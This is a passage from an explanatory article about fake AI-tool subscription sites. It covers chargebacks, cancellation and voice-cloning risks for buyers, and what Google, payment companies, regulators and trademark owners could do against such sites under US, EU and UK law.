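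The person will probably also get emails about the product they looked at. Anyone who never subscribed can safely treat any invoice or renewal notice from the site as fake. For those who did subscribe, the FTC notes that a company has no reason to ask for card details in a genuine automatic renewal notice, because it already has them.

### After paying

The buyer should first save evidence such as the landing page, price list, checkout, receipt and whatever appeared after payment, because the site could change or disappear. The buyer should also record the name on the card statement, since it may be the only clue to who received the money.

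The next step is to cancel by email and also through the site's cancellation button, if it has one. A short message is enough: "I cancel my subscription from today and withdraw permission for any further charges to my card." The buyer should keep a dated copy. It is better to cancel before removing the Google connection, because that may be the only way to log in and reach the cancellation button.

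The buyer can call the card issuer the same day and ask it to stop further payments to the seller. A new card number alone may not stop them, because some banks give new numbers to merchants with recurring charges. A replacement card still makes sense if the checkout looked suspicious, since a fake payment form could have captured the old number.

A buyer can try to get the money back through a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a card payment after a dispute. For most problems, the FTC advises people to contact the card issuer before the seller, so that they don't miss a deadline while waiting for replies. It recommends calling the bank or using its website, then sending a letter to the bank's address for billing disputes, preferably by certified mail.

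### How long does a buyer have?

In the United States, the buyer must send the letter within 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the charge. The FTC says the law protects credit card users more strongly than debit card users, though some debit card companies offer more protection than the law requires.

Visa's rules often allow longer. Chargebacks911, a payment-dispute company, says cardholders have up to 120 days from the transaction or the expected delivery, and less in some situations.

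Suppose a bank processed an $89 payment to the imitation site on 21 September 2026 and sent the statement on 5 October. The 60 days from the statement would end on 4 December, and the 120 days from the payment would end on 19 January 2027. Another $89 charge from the site on 21 October would have its own, later deadlines.

Annual plans are riskier. If a tool stopped working in the eighth month, well over 120 days after the payment, the buyer might have to argue about when the dispute period began. Chargeflow, another disputes company, explains that the 540-day limit mentioned in some articles covers only some cases of delayed delivery, such as pre-orders and travel.

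According to *Fair Credit Billing*, an archived guide to American credit card law, the bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days of receiving it and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

### Choosing the right grounds

The bank files the dispute with the card network, so the customer mainly needs to describe accurately what happened. The table matches some likely complaints about the subscription sites with the dispute grounds in Visa's merchant guidance, including its 2024 dispute guidelines.

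| What happened | Visa's ground | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site supplied no tool | Services not received | Screenshots of the account after payment |
| The seller posed as OpenAI | Misrepresentation | The landing page and OpenAI's real address |
| The tool didn't do what the site advertised | Not as described or defective | The advertised claim and the actual result |
| Charges continued after cancellation | Cancelled recurring transaction | The dated cancellation message |
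| The site hid its cancellation terms and refused a refund | Cancelled services | Screenshots of the whole checkout |

According to Quavo's *Misrepresentation 13.5*, a dispute-software company's summary of Visa's rules, the 120 days for misrepresentation run from the date the payment was processed or the date the customer received the service. For charges after cancellation, they run from the processing date. Quavo notes that the bank has to certify when the customer cancelled, so the dated email is worth having.

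A "no refunds" notice on the site doesn't prevent every dispute. Visa tells merchants that their return policy has no bearing on claims of misrepresentation or claims that a service was not as described.

European buyers may have another option, because Quavo's *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7* includes distance sales with a 14-day right to cancel under EU law. Exceptions include some digital content that the buyer agreed to receive immediately.

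Mastercard has similar categories. Its *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) has sections on recurring payments and on digital purchases of $25 or less, which could matter for the fake sites' cheapest plans. That edition is three years old, so a customer should ask the bank for the current rules and deadlines.

A buyer who agreed to the payment shouldn't claim that a stranger used the card, because that would be untrue and the seller might be able to disprove it with a record of the buyer's Google sign-in. Complaints about quality can also be difficult. According to Idaho Legal Aid's *Your Credit Card Rights*, US customers can't raise them as billing disputes, though in many cases they can withhold payment from the card company under a separate rule. "The site sold me GPT-6 Astra and supplied something else" is therefore a stronger complaint than "the answers weren't very good".

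### Files and voice recordings

A bank can reverse a payment, but there is no reliable way to take back a file uploaded to the site. The buyer can ask the site in writing to delete it and should keep a copy of the request. Even if the seller agrees, the buyer can't check whether other copies exist.

The next step depends on what the uploaded file contained. A buyer who uploaded a work contract should probably tell their employer, who may have to warn the other party. If the file contained a password, the buyer can change it. If the file contained a passport scan, they may need to ask the issuing authority about a replacement.

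A voice is harder to deal with because its owner can't replace it. VoicesCloning advertised that ten seconds of speech were enough to copy a voice, and an hour-long lecture recording contains far more. The speech is mostly the lecturer's, so a student who uploads the recording puts the lecturer's voice at risk.

People whose voice recordings may have reached a stranger can warn their relatives that a familiar voice on the phone doesn't prove who is calling. If a caller asks for money, the relative can hang up and call back on a number they already have. Anyone who accesses a bank account by voice should ask the bank for another method.

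## Which companies and laws could stop such sites?

A payment company could probably do the most damage to a network like this, because the sites exist to take card payments and approval to take them is hard to replace. Google could turn off the sign-in, and registrars and hosts could take sites offline, but an operator can replace those services fairly cheaply. American, European and British laws already forbid much of what the imitation sites did, so the harder task is finding the person responsible.

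As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that Google, a payment company, an imitated brand or an authority has acted against the network. The day after Malwarebytes published its findings, Markovic mentioned no suspended accounts or removed sites. But companies often close accounts without announcing it, so some of the sites may already have lost access to a service.

### What each service can see and switch off

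| Service | What it can see | What it can switch off | How the operator could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Contact and payment details, and the other domains in the account | The site's address | Rent another domain in minutes |
| Web host | The site's files and the account that manages them | The site itself | Copy the files to another host, often within a day |
| Google sign-in | The developer's Google account, the app's name and its logins | The Google button | Register with a new account, or ask for an email address and password |
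| Payment company | The owner's stated identity, bank account, sales and disputes | Card payments, and sometimes money not yet paid out | Persuade another company to approve the business |
| Search and advertising | Ads, landing pages and the advertiser's account | Ads and search listings | Open a new account or find visitors elsewhere |

A registrar can make a site unreachable at its address, but registrars' main duty to act is a poor fit for this network. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required them to act on good evidence of phishing, malware and a few similar abuses. Malwarebytes found no phishing or malware on the sites it examined. A registrar could still use its own terms of service to suspend the imitation GPT-6 Astra site, but it would have much less reason to suspend a voice-cloning site that merely omits its owner's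 name.

A web host's terms normally forbid fraud and trademark infringement. A host would probably do better to wait for a complaint about a particular site than to search its customers' files for the starter kit, because honest businesses use the same kit.

Payment companies know more about the sellers. They generally have to check a merchant's identity, and they see how many customers dispute the merchant's charges. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that payment companies have dropped, and other payment companies check it before they approve an applicant. A banned seller may therefore need a new identity as well as a new account.

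Recorded Future found that fake shops use fraudulent merchant accounts and that a criminal market helps their operators set up again quickly. A payment company earns fees on every sale, so it has little reason to investigate a merchant whose customers don't complain. An operator who spreads sales over many accounts may keep the number of disputes on each one too low to attract attention.

The card networks also have rules for subscriptions. Mastercard requires merchants to send a receipt with cancellation instructions after every charge, according to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026). Visa's rules of April 2020 require a reminder and a special label on the card statement, but only for free trials and introductory offers. The sites Dasic examined had no free trials, so these Visa rules would probably not cover them.

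Google Ads forbids advertisers from falsely implying a connection with a brand. Search Engine Journal reported that Google would enforce the rule from March 2024 by suspending violators and banning them from advertising again. It clearly covers an ad for a fake DaVinci Resolve site, but not an honest-looking ad for an unfamiliar brand.

Nobody has reported how visitors found the network, so an advertising ban might not have affected it. Impostors can also attract visitors by manipulating search results and posting spam comments, as the owners of lookalike sites described by Malwarebytes did.

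### What could Google do about the sign-in?

Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* cover apps that use Google only for login, so the network wasn't exempt just because it requested little data. The policies require an app's name and logo to represent it accurately. If an app misrepresents its identity or is meant to deceive users, Google can suspend its access to sign-in and other Google products.

The imitation GPT-6 Astra site looks like a clear violation, but from what is publicly known, VoicesCloning does not, unless its operator lied to Google or to visitors about something else.

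Google can shut down much more than a login button. In January 2019, a developer complained in *Google Cloud Project Suspended Due to User Data Policy Violation* (Ivanov, 2019) that Google had suspended the project behind an app with more than 50,000 users. Google's stated reason was that the app's permission requests might mislead people about who was asking. Ivanov reported getting no earlier warning and no details of the violation, only a button for appeals. This is only Ivanov's side of the dispute.

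Google keeps one name and logo for each project, so subscription sites that displayed different names probably had separate projects. If a single Google account owned all the projects, Google could disable sign-in across the network by suspending that account. But Dasic found several related email addresses, which suggests several accounts. Google would have to link these accounts before it could suspend them all, perhaps through shared phone numbers or login locations that Malwarebytes couldn't see.

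The operator could then switch to an ordinary email-and-password form. Some visitors would trust the site less without Google's sign-in page, but others would hardly notice.

A suspension could also lock paying customers out of the accounts they would use to cancel their subscriptions, while the payment company kept charging their cards. Google could reduce this harm by emailing the affected users when it suspends an app.

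### Should Google check every app that uses basic sign-in?

Dasic's account of the network is a reasonable argument for stricter checks. If a person at Google had to approve each copied site, launching 100 of them would take much longer, and the reviewer might notice that they all had the same checkout page.

Google tightened its checks on apps in 2017, after attackers spread a fake app called "Google Docs" that asked people for access to their Gmail. It improved its detection of misleading names and began to review some apps manually, according to *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017). Users would see an error message instead of the permissions page until the review ended. Google aimed to finish these reviews in three to seven business days, and Agarwal admitted that the changes might add "some friction".

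Some developers have waited far longer. In a forum thread titled *OAuth Verification stuck on Privacy Policy phase for over 6 weeks*, one wrote that Google had approved the app's home page and branding within days, then left its privacy policy under review. Another reported a wait of nearly three months. A developer in a second thread, *OAuth verification stalled at Privacy policy step*, had heard nothing for more than six weeks, while Google's control panel wrongly listed the project as having no reachable owner.

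Developers whose apps passed quickly rarely post about it, and at least one of these complaints concerned a request for sensitive data, so the threads don't show how long a typical app waits. But they suggest that Google would struggle if it put every login-only app into the same queue. The student who built PaperLark, the invented study app, could lose a university term to a three-month delay.

If honest developers far outnumber deceptive ones, a check can also delay many more honest apps than the deceptive ones it stops. In an invented example, people register 100,000 login-only apps in a year, and 200 of them are deceptive. A check that stops 80% of the deceptive apps and wrongly delays 2% of the honest ones would stop 160 deceptive apps and delay 1,996 honest ones, or about twelve honest apps for each deceptive one.

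Stricter checks could also make the sites that passed more convincing. Visitors may already think that Google's login page means Google trusts the seller, and a site that could call itself a "Google-verified business" would strengthen that impression. Company papers are also not hard to get. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", separate from the payment company Stripe, and got a website certificate in that name. Some browsers then displayed the name beside the site's address.

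A narrower check seems better, where Google would hold an app for review only if its name matches a well-known product or the app closely resembles dozens of others from related accounts. Companies could send Google the names of new products on launch day. Google already forbids names that people might confuse with other organisations' brands, so the check would mostly enforce an existing rule.

Such a check should catch "GPT-6 Astra" and "DaVinci Resolve". It would be less reliable for Astra AI, the study site, because many businesses use the Latin word "astra". It would not catch VoicesCloning unless Google also noticed the links between the accounts.

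### The American rule against impersonating a business

The FTC says its Impersonation Rule, which took effect in April 2024, bans falsely posing as a business, "directly or by implication", and misrepresenting a connection with one. Its examples include web addresses that misspell a company's name and deceptive use of its logo. Violators may have to refund customers and pay up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate.

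The FTC Act's general ban on deception already made imitation illegal before 2024. But in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's usual way of recovering victims' money under that ban alone. The FTC can still ask a court for refunds and penalties if a seller breaks a specific rule.

The rule fits the imitation GPT-6 Astra site well, because visitors would naturally assume the seller is OpenAI. It less certainly covers the site using Omegle's name, because it defines a business as an entity that "provides" goods or services, and Omegle stopped doing so in 2023.

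Sites with unfamiliar brands mostly fall outside the rule, since they don't pose as anyone else. The site that listed well-known companies as its customers may be an exception, because the rule also covers false claims of endorsement by a business. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials from people who don't exist. The starter kit's sample testimonials could break that rule on either kind of site.

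The FTC has also considered acting against suppliers. In 2024 Legal Dive reported on a proposal that could expose companies to enforcement if impostors used their AI or payment tools and the companies knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use them for impersonation. The starter kit's seller would probably have been safe, because most buyers of such a kit have no need to impersonate anyone.

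That proposal reached an informal hearing, which the FTC announced in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

### American rules on subscriptions

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) applies to online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. According to Rijo, it requires sellers to disclose the important terms before taking card details, get the customer's informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop further charges.

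ROSCA covers both kinds of site because it applies whatever name the seller uses. It is unclear whether the network violated ROSCA, because Dasic reported prices and plans but not the exact wording of the checkout or what happened when a customer tried to cancel.

The FTC tried to go further in October 2024, when it announced a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. Industry groups challenged it within days. By contrast, the FTC said that none of the 164 comments on an early notice of its Impersonation Rule opposed starting work on that rule.

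A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court's only objection was procedural: the FTC had skipped the preliminary economic analysis required for any rule that would affect the economy by more than $100 million.

The decision brought back the FTC's 1973 rule, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. That rule covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do, so it doesn't apply to an $89 monthly AI subscription.

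The FTC started again in March 2026 with its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a request for comments on whether to amend the old rule. The comment period closed on 13 April. The FTC could next propose specific changes or drop the matter, according to the law firm Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). As of early December, no new federal rule appeared to be in force.

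ROSCA still applies in the meantime, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). On 2 October 2026 the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer under it, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. They allege, among other things, that the retailer didn't adequately explain how to cancel automatic refills.

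New York City also has a click-to-cancel rule. It took effect on 1 October and requires companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

### Europe and Britain require sellers to identify themselves

European law deals more directly with the unfamiliar brands. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give their name, postal address and contact details before a consumer agrees to buy. They must also state the cost per billing period and how to end the contract. A site that sells subscriptions to people in the EU without giving a company name or address breaks this law, even if its tool works.

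US federal law has no equally broad duty for ordinary websites, so something that is only a warning sign in the United States can be a violation in France. The duty also applies to honest sellers, so PaperLark's developer would have to give European buyers a postal address even if she didn't want to.

EU consumers get up to 12 extra months to use their 14-day right to cancel if the seller doesn't tell them about it. Since 19 June 2026, sellers have had to provide a withdrawal button on their websites. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading people about who is selling, which covers the imitation sites.

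If nothing else would work and consumers face serious harm, European authorities can order a host to block a site or a registrar to delete its domain, even if they haven't found the operator.

Britain has similar rules on identity and a 14-day right to cancel. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires most offers to consumers to state the seller's identity and address. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

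The same act contains new subscription rules that require easier cancellation and reminders before renewal. The government first planned to start them in spring 2026, then postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest, so British buyers may need to check whether they apply yet.

All these British and European rules can apply to both kinds of site. But a fine of 10% of turnover has little effect on a site if nobody knows who runs it.

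### What the imitated companies could do

OpenAI or Blackmagic Design, which makes DaVinci Resolve, could sue for trademark infringement without waiting for a regulator. Either company would have to show that buyers were likely to think it ran or approved the site. Trademark law therefore applies to the imitation sites but not to VoicesCloning, unless its name or logo is too close to someone else's.

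If the product's name is in the domain, the company can use an international dispute procedure that is cheaper than a lawsuit. It has to prove that the domain is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the domain's owner has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the owner registered and used it in bad faith. If the company wins, it can have the domain cancelled or transferred, but it gets no money. A simple case at the World Intellectual Property Organization costs about $1,500 in fees, while a domain can cost $10.

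American law also lets a trademark owner sue over the domain itself when it can't find the registrant. This works well for .com addresses because the company that runs .com is in Virginia, where a court can order it to transfer the name.

Some of the imitated brands are better placed than others to take legal action. In 2024 the US trademark office refused to register "GPT" for OpenAI because it merely describes a type of model, so OpenAI might have to rely on the full product name or its logo. OpenCut is an open-source project and may have less money for lawyers. Omegle's owner risks losing its trademark because the site closed in November 2023, and American law presumes that an owner has abandoned a trademark after three years without use.

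### When nobody knows who the operator is

The FTC can demand records from companies such as registrars and payment processors, which may let it identify an operator who is anonymous to customers. It can also pursue foreign sellers who harm Americans, and exchange evidence with authorities abroad. A court order is harder to enforce if the operator and the money are both in a country that won't help.

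Enforcement is much easier against a known company, such as Cleo AI, which runs a cash advance app. The FTC accused Cleo of misleading customers about how much money they could get and how quickly, and of making subscriptions hard to cancel. The company agreed to a $17 million settlement in 2025, so no court ruled on the accusations. On 8 October 2026 Newsroom America reported that the FTC was sending more than $15.8 million to affected customers.

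In the Cleo case, the FTC knew which company to accuse, and the company had the money to pay. To repay customers of the imitation GPT-6 Astra site, an authority would first have to identify the seller and then find the money before the seller moved it. A payment company that still held some of the money could freeze it much sooner.
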